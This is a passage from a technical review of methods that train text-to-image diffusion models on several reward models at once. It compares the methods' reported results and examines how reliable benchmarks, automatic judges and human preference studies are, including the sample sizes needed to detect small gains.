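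Merging works only if the models have the same architecture, and there is no general reason to expect the average of two networks to behave like a compromise between them. Merging may work here because both models start from the same base and stay close to it. In CaPO's experiments, merged models usually scored a little below those trained with FRS.

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine the models' predictions instead of their weights. At each denoising step, model $i$ predicts a bell curve for the next, less noisy image, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. Their method, MSDDA, draws the next image from a combined bell curve:

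$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\,\mu_i$$

If all the variances are equal, this is the weighted average of the predictions. Otherwise, a model with a narrower bell curve has more influence.

Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches with two versions of SD1.5, one trained on ImageReward and one on VILA, using prompts about colored objects. The table gives average scores, with VILA rescaled to a range similar to ImageReward's. The original SD1.5 scored 0.22 on ImageReward and −0.15 on VILA.

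| Weight on ImageReward | Merged weights: ImageReward | Merged weights: VILA | MSDDA: ImageReward | MSDDA: VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | −0.12 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

MSDDA did at least as well as rewarded soups on both scores at every setting, but it runs every model at every step, so with two models an image took 10.1 seconds instead of 5.1. The test may have put rewarded soups at a disadvantage, because the two models used different amounts of noise during generation and averaging their weights does not reconcile that difference.

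Zhang and colleagues prove that their combination is exactly optimal for a substitute objective, assuming that each single-reward model is optimal. Under this objective, the value of each denoising step is the expected reward if the *original* model finished the image, but in practice the combined model finishes it.

### Voting on each pair

*BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combines rewards by vote. It takes the image pairs in Pick-a-Pic, ignores the human labels, and scores both images with HPS, CLIP, PickScore and an aesthetic model. Each scorer votes $+1$ if it rates the first image at least as high as the second and $-1$ otherwise. The sign of the total decides the winner, and Diffusion-DPO trains on the relabeled pairs. Because only the order of the two scores matters, a reward with a larger scale has no extra influence.

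BalancedDPO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model every 100 steps during its 2,000 steps of training. Each replacement resets the implicit rewards to zero, so DPO again pushes on pairs the model had already learned as strongly as at the start of training. Because $\beta$ limits only the drift since the last copy, the model can move much further from the original than in ordinary DPO.

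The table gives win rates in percent against the original SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts. For each prompt, Tamboli and colleagues generated five images with each model and compared the highest scores, so the win rates apply to the best of five images rather than a typical one.

| Training | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, human labels | 70.7 | 57.2 | 56.2 | 52.9 |
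| Labels from the sum of raw scores | 69.7 | 31.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Labels from the sum of standardized scores | 84.3 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| Labels from one scorer, drawn at random each step | 83.8 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 38.0 |
| Votes, fixed reference model | 63.0 | 60.9 | 47.1 | 53.9 |
| Updated reference model, no votes | 82.5 | 62.3 | 46.1 | 43.4 |
| BalancedDPO (votes and updates) | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 |

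BalancedDPO has the highest win rate in every column. Voting with a fixed reference model does worse than Diffusion-DPO on HPS and PickScore, so the method's success depends on combining voting with updating the reference model. BalancedDPO's largest advantage over standardized sums is on CLIP, where its win rate is 78.5% compared with 42.5%.

Some of the other ablations are hard to explain. A model trained only on PickScore's labels had a PickScore win rate of 43.8%, so it did worse than the original model on the score it was learning from. Training only on CLIP's labels gave a CLIP win rate of 57.9%, far below the 78.5% from four mixed votes. Either the single-score runs went badly or the results vary a lot between runs, and either way, the comparison with BalancedDPO is less convincing.

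The method also helped newer models, though less evenly. On SDXL, its win rates against the original model were 98% on HPS, 88% on CLIP and 62% on PickScore, but only 44% on aesthetics, where Diffusion-DPO's was 21%. On SD3-M, with prompts from the Parti set, all four win rates were between 58% and 64%. These tests used the same four scorers that supplied the votes.

#### What a vote leaves out

A vote ignores how much better one image scores than another, as Tamboli and colleagues acknowledge. If image A has calibrated rewards of 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10, and image B has 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90, A wins by three votes to one, even though it leads by only 0.01 on each of the first three rewards and trails by 0.80 on the fourth. Averaging the rewards would select B, because its large lead on the fourth outweighs A's small leads on the others.

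Four voters can also tie. If the votes were independent coin tosses, 6 of the 16 outcomes would be ties, or 37.5% of pairs. Real scorers agree more often than that, but ties will still occur. The written rule gives the win to the second image unless the first has a majority, so a tie would produce an arbitrary label. If a tie were instead given the sign of zero, which is zero, the pair's gradient would be zero and the pair would drop out of training.

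Ties weaken one of the main arguments for voting. Tamboli and colleagues point out that if two equally weighted reward models disagree about a pair, the gradients of their separate DPO losses cancel and the model learns nothing from that pair. They say a majority vote resolves the conflict, but two scorers that disagree are tied, so there is no majority.

If the four rewards split three to one, adding their separate losses gives a graded label like those described earlier. The combined loss is lowest when the implicit rewards correspond to a 75% preference for the winner. A vote turns this into a 100% preference, which gives a stronger training signal but treats a narrow majority as unanimous.

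When a prompt has more than two images, majorities can contradict each other. Take three scorers with these rankings:

| Scorer | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Image A beats image B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of implicit rewards can satisfy all three labels, because A would have to score higher than itself. DPO's gradients on the three pairs cancel when the three images have equal implicit rewards.

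A cycle of three clear majorities can't happen with exactly four scorers. Each majority needs at least three votes, so the cycle needs at least nine. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in the cycle, so four scorers supply at most eight votes. But two clear majorities and a tie are possible, and an arbitrary tie-break can complete the cycle.

The scoring models aren't independent either. HPS and PickScore are both versions of CLIP, so together with CLIP they have three of the four votes and can outvote the aesthetic model whenever a flaw they share affects their scores. Tamboli and colleagues suggest giving some models more votes than others, but that brings back the problem of choosing weights.

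### Moving images toward a frontier for each prompt

Ba and colleagues use optimal transport rather than preference pairs. Before training, their method generates 50 images for each prompt, scores them on all the rewards and keeps the upper frontier. Training then moves newly generated images toward that frontier, so the target reflects what the model can achieve on that prompt.

#### The case against one global target

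The argument by Ba and colleagues against a single target, described earlier, concerns losses of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R^k(x)$$

where $C$ is the same for every prompt. On prompts where $C$ exceeds the reward ceiling, they argue, the loss can keep falling only through hacked images, which have at least one reward above the ceiling but look worse to people than any acceptable image.

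The constant $C$ can't cause reward hacking, though, because it does not depend on the image, so it disappears from the gradient and doesn't affect training. The problem is that this loss always rewards a higher score and has no stopping point. A prompt-specific target and CaPO's regression target both provide one, and a drift penalty also limits how far training can go.

#### From source to target

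Optimal transport matches one set of points to another so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. Here each point is an image's list of rewards, and the distances are squared. Suppose two generated images have rewards of (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2), and the frontier contains (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.5). Matching the first image to the first frontier point and the second to the second gives a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The opposite matching gives 0.37 + 0.37 = 0.74. The method chooses the matching with the smaller total, so each image moves toward the compromise nearest to it, and the images don't all converge on a single balance of rewards.

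The training loss is the distance between matched scores, so it depends on their scales. Without rescaling, a typical ICT gap would contribute more than 10,000 times as much to the loss as a typical HP gap. The gradient of the loss passes back through the reward models and the last two denoising steps into the image model.

The method also removes reward models during training. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares new images with examples of the damage each reward model tends to cause, such as oversaturation and vertical stripes for HPS or blurred, pixelated texture for CLIP. If it finds such damage, the method drops that reward model and returns to an earlier checkpoint. On 200 test cases, GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human experts 90.5% of the time.

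In the main run, training dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, leaving only ICT and HP, the two models that Ba and colleagues classify as strong. From step 800, each image moved toward whichever other new images for the same prompt dominated it, instead of toward the frontier computed in advance, so the target could improve along with the model.

#### Joint domination and joint collapse

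An average can rise while many images get worse on some reward. Ba and colleagues therefore count how many images improve on every reward at once. They compare each of $N$ test images with the baseline model's image for the same prompt. If $n_{\text{up}}$ test images dominate their baseline image, and $n_{\text{down}}$ are dominated by it, the joint domination rate (JDR) and joint collapse rate (JCR) for $K$ rewards are

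$$\mathrm{JDR}_K = \frac{n_{\text{up}}}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{JCR}_K = \frac{n_{\text{down}}}{N}$$

If training changed nothing and the rewards were independent, both rates would be 25% by chance with two rewards ($K = 2$) and 6.25% with four ($K = 4$).

The results below are percentages on Parti prompts, with the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo as the baseline. $\mathrm{JDR}_2$ covers ICT and HP, while $\mathrm{JDR}_4$ and $\mathrm{JCR}_4$ cover all four rewards.

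| Method | JDR₂ | JDR₄ | JCR₄ | ICT wins | HP wins | CLIP wins | HPS wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.15 | 13.73 | 4.11 | 52.45 | 90.26 | 44.30 | 57.29 |
| Weighted sum, 2:3:2:3 | 28.31 | 13.42 | 2.57 | 50.80 | 56.43 | 46.51 | 86.03 |
| Rewarded soup, equal weights | 27.02 | 11.15 | 3.74 | 50.55 | 54.17 | 42.16 | 81.92 |
| Optimal transport | 47.98 | 17.10 | 2.39 | 56.43 | 85.23 | 43.63 | 61.70 |

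Optimal transport has the best joint rates, but only about 17% of its images improved on all four rewards, and about 2% got worse on all four. The other four in five improved on some rewards and got worse on others. Its CLIP win rate was 43.63%, so most images scored below the original model's on that measure of prompt match, although ICT, which also measures prompt match, improved.

Optimal transport's lead of almost 12 points over HP alone in $\mathrm{JDR}_2$ depends on a doubtful baseline figure. The reported $\mathrm{JDR}_2$ for HP alone is 36.15%, which is inconsistent with that model's win rates. If 52.45% of its images improved on ICT and 90.26% improved on HP, at least 42.71% must have improved on both. So at least one of the three figures is wrong, or they don't all describe the same images. If the win rates are right, the lead is at most 5.3 points. Multiplying the two win rates,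 which assumes that gains on ICT and HP are independent, gives 47.3% for HP alone. The same calculation gives 48.1% for optimal transport, almost exactly the reported figure, and comes within 2.5 points for every weighted sum and rewarded soup that Ba and colleagues tested.

Human judgments also favored optimal transport. Ten annotators compared images for prompts from DiffusionDB, and the method won 76.3% of comparisons against the original model, 79.6% against the 2:3:2:3 weighted sum, 74.2% against the rewarded soup and 61.3% against the model trained on HP alone. Ba and colleagues say they used 300 prompts, but the exact percentages they report can't come from 300 prompts or 3,000 votes, though all of them could come from 93 comparisons. If the study made only 93 comparisons per baseline, the win rate against HP alone has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

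In the ablation, the precomputed frontier alone gave a $\mathrm{JDR}_2$ of 34.07%. Adding the GPT-4o checks raised it to 38.54%, and the later switch to new images raised it to 47.98%. Computing the frontiers took 2 hours, about 12% of the training time.

### GRPO for images

To apply GRPO to a diffusion model, developers treat denoising as a series of decisions. At each step, the model takes the prompt and a noisy image and draws a slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution, so the probability of that draw is easy to compute.

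GRPO generates each image itself, so it can record the denoising path and doesn't need Diffusion-DPO's approximation.

For each step, let $\rho$ be the probability of the recorded draw under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that generated the image. *POCA* gives the quantity to maximize, averaged over steps and images, as

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

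where $A$ is the image's advantage (its standardized score within the group), and clipping keeps $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, training makes each step toward a good image more likely until its probability is 10% higher than when the model drew it. Beyond that, there is nothing more to gain. For a bad image, the incentive ends once the probability is 10% lower. Every step of an image has the same advantage, since the reward models score only the finished picture.

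The price is that the model has to keep generating and scoring new images throughout training, whereas CaPO does this once.

### POCA: frontiers inside GRPO

POCA uses GRPO to improve models that draw text in images. Training that focuses on spelling can make the rest of the picture worse. The three rewards are CLIP for prompt match, HPSv2.1 for aesthetics and a text reader that measures how closely the letters match the requested text.

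For each prompt, POCA generates 16 images and finds their upper and lower frontiers. It then updates the model to raise the probability of images on the upper frontier and lower that of images on the lower one. Images on neither frontier get an advantage of zero, so they don't affect the update. POCA resembles FRS, but it doesn't form pairs, and its frontiers change as the model improves.

The filter may remove fewer images than it seems to. With 16 images and three independent rewards, the calculation in the section on Pareto frontiers gives an average of 6.5 images on each frontier, including 1.3 that are on both. Together, the frontiers would hold almost 12 of the 16 images, and more if the rewards conflict.

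POCA also uses a curriculum that shifts from easy prompts toward hard ones over three stages. At the start of each stage, it ranks prompts by how accurately the current model spells the requested text. Easy prompts fall from 60% of the training prompts in the first stage to 10% in the last, while hard prompts rise from 10% to 30%.

The base model was AnyText. The table gives results on English prompts, including the comparisons in *POCA*'s appendix. Sentence accuracy counts only text that is entirely correct.

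| Training | Sentence accuracy | CLIP | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original AnyText) | 0.7041 | 0.8827 | 0.2624 |
| GRPO on an equal-weight sum | 0.7246 | 0.8970 | 0.2708 |
| Upper frontier only | 0.7227 | 0.8990 | 0.2710 |
| Lower frontier only | 0.7274 | 0.9019 | 0.2712 |
| Both frontiers | 0.7378 | 0.8996 | 0.2700 |
| Harmonic mean of the rewards | 0.7400 | 0.9029 | 0.2678 |
| Both frontiers and curriculum (POCA) | 0.7651 | 0.8985 | 0.2694 |

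Frontier selection raised sentence accuracy by 1.3 points over the weighted sum, and the curriculum added another 2.7. The aesthetic score fell from 0.2708 to 0.2694 but stayed well above the original model's. The curriculum ranks prompts by spelling, which probably explains why spelling improved most.

Using both frontiers gave better spelling than using either alone. But the model that learned only from the lower frontier had higher CLIP and HPS scores than the one that used both, and it beat the model that learned only from the upper frontier on all three measures. Bad examples were therefore at least as useful as good ones, which supports learning from the lower frontier too, as CaPO does, rather than only from undominated images, as Parrot does.

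The harmonic mean is a strong alternative because it is simple. Unlike the ordinary average, it depends heavily on the lowest reward. Rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.54, so a beautiful image with bad spelling still scores low. Without using frontiers, the harmonic mean matched frontier selection on spelling (0.7400 compared with 0.7378) and did better on CLIP, but somewhat worse on aesthetics. POCA's advantage over the harmonic mean therefore seems to come mainly from the curriculum.

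The results on other data are similar. On Chinese prompts, sentence accuracy rose from 0.6782 with the weighted sum to 0.6867 with frontier selection and 0.6942 with the curriculum. On a text-drawing model based on SDXL, the full method raised sentence accuracy from 0.5950 to 0.6218 on English prompts. In a study with 22 participants and 50 sets of images, people preferred POCA to both AnyText and the GRPO baseline on spelling, prompt match and aesthetics.

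### Leaving the trade-off to the user

Except for the merged models, all the trained models above have a fixed balance of rewards. ParetoSlider trains a single model whose balance the user can change for each image. Along with the prompt, the model receives a list of weights $\omega$ that add up to 1, such as 0.7 for photorealism and 0.3 for a sketch-like style.

During training, each prompt comes with randomly drawn weights, and the model generates a group of images for that combination. *ParetoSlider* standardizes each reward within the group, computes a separate loss for each and adds the losses using the requested weights:

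$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \omega_m \Big[\rho_m \lVert v_+ - v \rVert^2 + (1-\rho_m)\lVert v_- - v \rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $v$ is the true direction between the image and the noise added to it. $v_+$ is the prediction of an older copy of the model, moved slightly toward the current model's prediction, and $v_-$ is the older prediction moved the same distance in the opposite direction. $\rho_m$ is 0.5 for an image with an average score on reward $m$ and higher for a better one. The model lowers the loss mainly by denoising the image better when $\rho_m$ is high, as in ordinary training, and mainly by denoising it worse when $\rho_m$ is low. Because the weights are part of the input, the model can learn a different response to each setting of them.

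In the main test, ParetoSlider trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to move between photorealism and sketches, and evaluated the result with other scoring models. Hypervolume is the area of the score chart that a method's results dominate, so a larger value means better trade-offs. Order is the rank correlation between the requested weights and the measured scores. The last column gives the largest visual difference between neighboring settings.

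| Method | Hypervolume (higher is better) | Order (1 is perfect) | Largest jump (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.024 | 0.962 | 0.529 |
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.011 | 1.000 | 0.615 |
| Rewarded soup | 0.010 | 0.952 | 0.625 |
| Separate models with fixed weights | 0.007 | 0.870 | 0.666 |

ParetoSlider's single model had more than twice the hypervolume of any competing method in the table. Prompt rewriting came second and needed no training, but it offered only three settings. With two rewards, ParetoSlider lengthened a training epoch only slightly, from 17.3 to 18.0 minutes, and its added layers made up less than 0.5% of the network.

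Part of this success comes from standardizing each reward separately. A version that added the raw rewards first collapsed toward photorealism even when the user asked for an equal mix. *ParetoSlider* gives two theoretical reasons for keeping the rewards separate. Adding rewards with unequal spreads distorts their weights, and limiting extreme advantages affects each reward differently than it affects their sum. Only the distortion seems to matter at the settings used, because the limit applies to advantages above 5 and no standardized score can exceed 4.8 in a group of 24 images or fewer.

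Photorealism and sketching are also unusual rewards because they are opposite styles, and a user can easily say which one they want. How a user should set a slider between prompt match and beauty is less obvious, since most people want both. ParetoSlider, too, uses weighted sums, so it isn't guaranteed to reach every compromise.

### When each method suits

None of these studies compares all the methods on the same base model and rewards, so the choice of method depends mostly on what a developer has and needs.

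| Method | Suits a developer who | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | has few rewards, can standardize them and knows how much each should count | a new balance requires a new training run |
| Rewarded soup | already has one model per reward and wants fast generation | the merged model may not behave like a compromise |
| MSDDA | has one model per reward and can accept slower generation | running time grows with the number of models |
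| BalancedDPO | has existing pairs and an odd number of scorers whose scales can't be trusted | votes ignore the size of each lead |
| Optimal transport | can send gradients through the reward models and worries about reward hacking | complex, and dropped rewards may get worse |
| POCA | trains online with conflicting rewards and can rank prompts by difficulty | much of the gain comes from the curriculum |
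| ParetoSlider | wants users to choose the balance for each image | users have to know what balance they want |

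## Testing whether the trained model is better

Most of the win rates so far came from the reward models used in training, so they don't show whether the images got better. A more convincing test uses new prompts, then reward models not used in training, then benchmarks that check whether each part of a prompt appears in the image, and finally human raters.

### New prompts and new scores

CaPO passes the first test, since its training prompts came from DiffusionDB and its test prompts from other collections. New prompts matter most when a developer trains on a benchmark's own score. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) examined a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium whose GenEval score had risen from 0.63 to 0.95 through reinforcement learning. On 398 new prompts, many of them harder, two automatic judges accepted 68.0% of its images and 41.2% of the original model's. The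 improvement therefore carried over, though the new prompts used the same sentence templates as GenEval.

The case for new reward models is clear from an experiment in which Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP alone. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. A developer who checked only CLIP would have seen steady progress. ICT, which also measures prompt match, rose by 6.2%, so a new reward model can miss the damage if it resembles the old one. (The joint domination rate, which counts only images that improve on every reward, is another safeguard.)

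CaPO's best evidence of this kind is the earlier comparison, where training on PickScore also improved MPS, VQAscore and VILA. The gains on VQAscore and VILA are more independent evidence than the gain on MPS, which is a CLIP model like PickScore.

### Why average score and win rate can disagree

An average counts the size of every change, while a win rate counts only its direction. Here are two imaginary trained models, with one image for each of five prompts:

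| Prompt | Original model | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 19 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Win rate against the original | – | 80% | 20% |

A single bad failure can lower the average score of a model that is slightly better on most prompts, and a single very high score can raise the average of one that is slightly worse on most. Something like the first case occurred in CaPO's experiments. When Lee and colleagues merged three versions of SD3-M trained with DPO, the merged model won 56.1% of comparisons on MPS, but its average MPS was 13.39, the same as the original SD3-M's.

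Lee and colleagues consider the win rate a better guide than the average score to how well a model generalizes across prompts. The win rate keeps a few extreme scores from deciding the result, but it doesn't show how bad the failures are, so a developer needs both.

Their win rate compares every image from one model with every image from the other. If the original model's two images for a prompt score 10 and 12 and the trained model's score 11 and 13, the trained model wins three of the four comparisons, or 75%. Four images from each model give 16 comparisons, but these reuse the same eight images, so treating them as separate evidence would make the result look too certain. Bhatnagar avoids this with a paired bootstrap, which draws whole prompts at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the models. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference varies.

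### CaPO on GenEval and T2I-CompBench

GenEval has 553 short prompts in six categories. An object detector looks for the requested objects, CLIP identifies their colors, and the detected boxes give their positions. T2I-CompBench covers more attributes. It uses a question-answering model to score color, shape, texture and complex prompts, a detector for spatial relations, and CLIP for other relations.

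Lee and colleagues reported these results in early 2025, using the versions of CaPO trained on three rewards:

| Test | SDXL | SDXL with CaPO | SD3-M | SD3-M with CaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GenEval, overall** | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Two objects | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Counting | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Matching colors to objects | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Position | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
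| **T2I-CompBench:** color | 0.592 | 0.646 | 0.775 | 0.788 |
| Shape | 0.500 | 0.537 | 0.546 | 0.572 |
| Texture | 0.608 | 0.633 | 0.712 | 0.731 |
| Complex prompts | 0.465 | 0.491 | 0.505 | 0.509 |
| Spatial relations | 0.159 | 0.172 | 0.221 | 0.230 |
| Other relations | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.309 | 0.313 |

GenEval's other two categories, single objects and single colors, were already easy and rose by at most 0.02.

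Counting improved most, while position did not improve at all, possibly because CaPO learns only from the base model's own images, which rarely get positions right. In Bhatnagar's study, a person looking through eight images from the original SD3.5 Medium found a correct one for only 52% of the prompts that specified a position. If all 16 of CaPO's candidates for a prompt have the wrong layout, no pair includes a correct one for the model to learn from.

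We can learn little about any model from the CLIP scores in the last row of the table. Lee and colleagues also tested three larger models, and all seven scored between 0.304 and 0.314. Su and colleagues found that CLIP chose the right caption only 55.4% of the time on Winoground, a test whose captions put the same things in different arrangements.

The overall GenEval gains are small enough that random variation between images matters. With four images per prompt, this variation gives the difference between two models a standard error of at most about 1.5 points, so gains of 4 and 3 points are probably real. With one image per prompt, the standard error could be as high as 3 points. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) measured this kind of noise in its own evaluation and found that a single score for SD3.5 Medium had a standard error of about 1.3 points with one image per prompt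 and 0.6 with four. The standard errors for FLUX.2-klein were about twice as large.

### The benchmarks have aged

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) points out that GenEval scores have risen to about 0.90 for recent models. The right training data can also raise them quickly. *CoRe* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one small model on 120,000 examples raised its GenEval score from 0.505 to 0.826, but raised its score on DPG-Bench, which uses long prompts, only from 78.3 to 82.3.

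The detector has also become less accurate on modern images. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had three people check each image from eight generators and compared their verdicts with the automatic scores. They call the growing gap benchmark drift. The last column below gives human verdicts on their replacement benchmark, GenEval 2:

| Model | GenEval, automatic | GenEval, people | GenEval 2, people |
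|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 4.3 |
| SD3-M | 69.8 | 75.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 31.0 |

The automatic score puts Qwen-Image 6 points ahead of Gemini, but people rated Gemini slightly higher. When another model first added detail to the prompts, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's images, which leaves almost no room for improvement. *EPIC* (2026) found the same kind of error in its own results. GenEval had failed 227 images, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them satisfied the prompt. That audit covered only images that GenEval failed, so it can't show how many bad images GenEval passed.

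For SD3-M, the detector's error of 5.4 points is larger than CaPO's 3-point gain. The gain could still be real, because an error that is the same before and after training cancels out. But preference training changes how images look, which may make the detector more or less accurate.

T2I-CompBench has had less scrutiny, though Kamath and colleagues criticize some of its prompts as ambiguous. One mentions the "rich, complex flavors" of an aged wine, and no one can clearly tell whether a picture shows those.

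GenEval 2 has 800 prompts that combine 3 to 10 objects, attributes, counts and relations, and an image passes only if every part is right. Soft-TIFA scores images automatically by using a vision-language model to answer one question per part, then taking the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct answers. One missing part lowers this score sharply. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. Kamath and colleagues found that Soft-TIFA agreed with human judgments better than VQAscore did. VQAscore also agrees less with human judgments on images from generators newer than the vision-language model it uses.

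Scores on GenEval 2 are still low. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), which trains a model on feedback about its own images, reports raising the geometric-mean score from 33.0 to 35.5. GenOlympiad is harder, with prompts such as 23 dice that add up to 131. Nano Banana Pro, the best image generator that Hu and colleagues tested, fully satisfied 23.9% of the prompts it was scored on, and GPT-Image-2.5 satisfied 14.9%. SD3.5 Medium satisfied only 1.0%, so the benchmark is of little use for measuring small improvements in the models that most preference-training studies use.

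### How far to trust automatic judges

Vision-language models agree with people most on narrow questions. Hu and colleagues collected human answers to 365 questions about generated images, and their automatic system gave the same answer on 95.3%. Part of this agreement comes from having the model first mark the relevant objects or lines in the image, which raised agreement on 117 hard questions from 68.4% to 91.5%. For images built from several reference pictures, *MDMR-Bench* (2026) reports about 85% agreement on yes/no checklists for three proprietary judges and 80% for the open model Qwen3-VL-32B.

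Choosing the better of two images is harder. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), the source of the MMRB2 pairs in the earlier accuracy table, found that judges chose the labeled winner only 47% to 66% of the time on prompts that require world knowledge. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-4o, long a common choice of judge, chose the labeled winner 59% of the time, and people did so over 90% of the time. The benchmark includes only pairs on which experts strongly agreed, so both figures would probably be lower on pairs that are closer in quality.

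Automatic judges also tend to report differences where people see none. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three vision-language models compared how strongly two images expressed a cultural value. By majority vote, people rated the images about the same in 30 of the 60 pairs, while the models did so in only 5. The models agreed with each other 74% of the time and people only 54%, so agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that its automatic judge was too lenient about flaws such as unreadable text, although the judge's ratings of prompt match tracked human ratings well.

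If a judge's mistakes are random, a developer can make up for them with more comparisons. Suppose people prefer the trained model's image 54.5% of the time and the judge agrees with them on 75% of pairs. The judge will then report a win rate of

$$0.545 \times 0.75 + 0.455 \times 0.25 = 52.25\%$$

The lead has halved, so detecting it takes about four times as many comparisons. That is affordable when a machine does the judging.

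Mistakes that favor one model are a bigger problem, because more comparisons don't remove them. Bhatnagar compared the model trained on the GenEval reward with a simpler method that needs no further training, in which the original model made 16 images and a vision-language model picked one. People and two automatic judges then decided whether each image was correct:

| Judge | Best of 16 from the original | One image from the trained model | Difference, in points |
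|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| Object detector, similar to the training reward | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |
| Vision-language model, similar to the picker | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |

Each automatic judge was off by more than 5 points in favor of the method it resembled. The detector passed 89.7% of the trained model's correct images but 78.9% of the picker's correct ones. The vision-language model passed 34.7% of the picker's wrong images but 18.8% of the trained model's. The picker had already selected images that look right to a vision-language model, so a similar judge missed many of the same mistakes. An error of this size could create or erase a gain like CaPO's on GenEval.

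### What people thought of CaPO

Lee and colleagues also ran a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each of three comparisons used 200 prompts, and five raters picked the better-looking image in each pair. The instructions defined a good image as beautiful and faithful to the text, so each answer combines both qualities. *Alchemist* (2025) instead has trained assessors judge prompt match, beauty, complexity and defects separately, which would show where an improvement lies.

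CaPO's images won 54.5% of the votes against SDXL, 53.5% against SD3-M and 52.0% against the Diffusion-DPO version of SDXL. Each result rests on 1,000 answers. If all of them were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

and the 95% margin of error about 3.1 points. On that assumption, the wins over the two base models are statistically significant. The 52.0% against Diffusion-DPO is not, since two equally good models would produce a result at least that far from 50% about one time in five.

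The answers aren't independent, though, because five people judged each pair. If one image is clearly better, all five will probably choose it, and the fifth answer adds little. When the overall vote is close to even and two raters agree on a share $a$ of pairs, the correlation between their answers is $\rho = 2a - 1$. Having five raters per pair then multiplies the variance by $1 + 4\rho$. The study's supplement gives no agreement rate, so the table uses the rates mentioned earlier for HPSv2's data (about 60%) and HPSv3's (76.5%):

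| Agreement between raters | Equivalent independent answers | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 60% | 556 | 2.1 points | 4.2 points |
| 76.5% | 321 | 2.8 points | 5.5 points |
| 100% | 200 | 3.5 points | 6.9 points |

At 60% agreement, only the win over SDXL is still significant, and at 76.5% none of the three results is. People may well prefer CaPO's images to the base models', since both of those comparisons favor CaPO, as do the automatic scores. It's unclear whether they prefer them to Diffusion-DPO's. The study also compared single images, so it couldn't show whether a model's images for the same prompt had become more alike. Testing that requires separate diversity measures.

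### How many judgments a small gain needs

A study should be large enough to detect a real improvement most of the time. The usual standard is an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. For a true win rate of $0.5 + d$, that takes roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{d^2}$$

independent judgments:

| True win rate | Independent judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
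| 55% | 780 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Detecting a two-point gain, from 50% to 52%, takes about 4,900 judgments. With 1,000 judgments, even if all were independent, a study would detect such a gain only about a quarter of the time. FiFA's lead in its human study, 54.8% to 37.0%, was large enough to detect with 400 prompts.

New prompts are a better use of raters' time than repeated votes on the same pair. With one rater per prompt, a developer needs 4,900 prompts and 4,900 answers. With five raters per prompt who agree 60% of the time, the developer needs only about 1,760 prompts but 8,800 answers.

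Pass/fail benchmarks need similar sample sizes. In Bhatnagar's first human check, the two methods got different verdicts on 96 of the 398 prompts. At that rate of disagreement, and with one image per prompt from each method, detecting a two-point difference in accuracy would take about 4,700 prompts. In an earlier check on 80 prompts, the trained model was ahead by 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.3 points behind to 8.8 points ahead.

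## What preference training costs in other qualities

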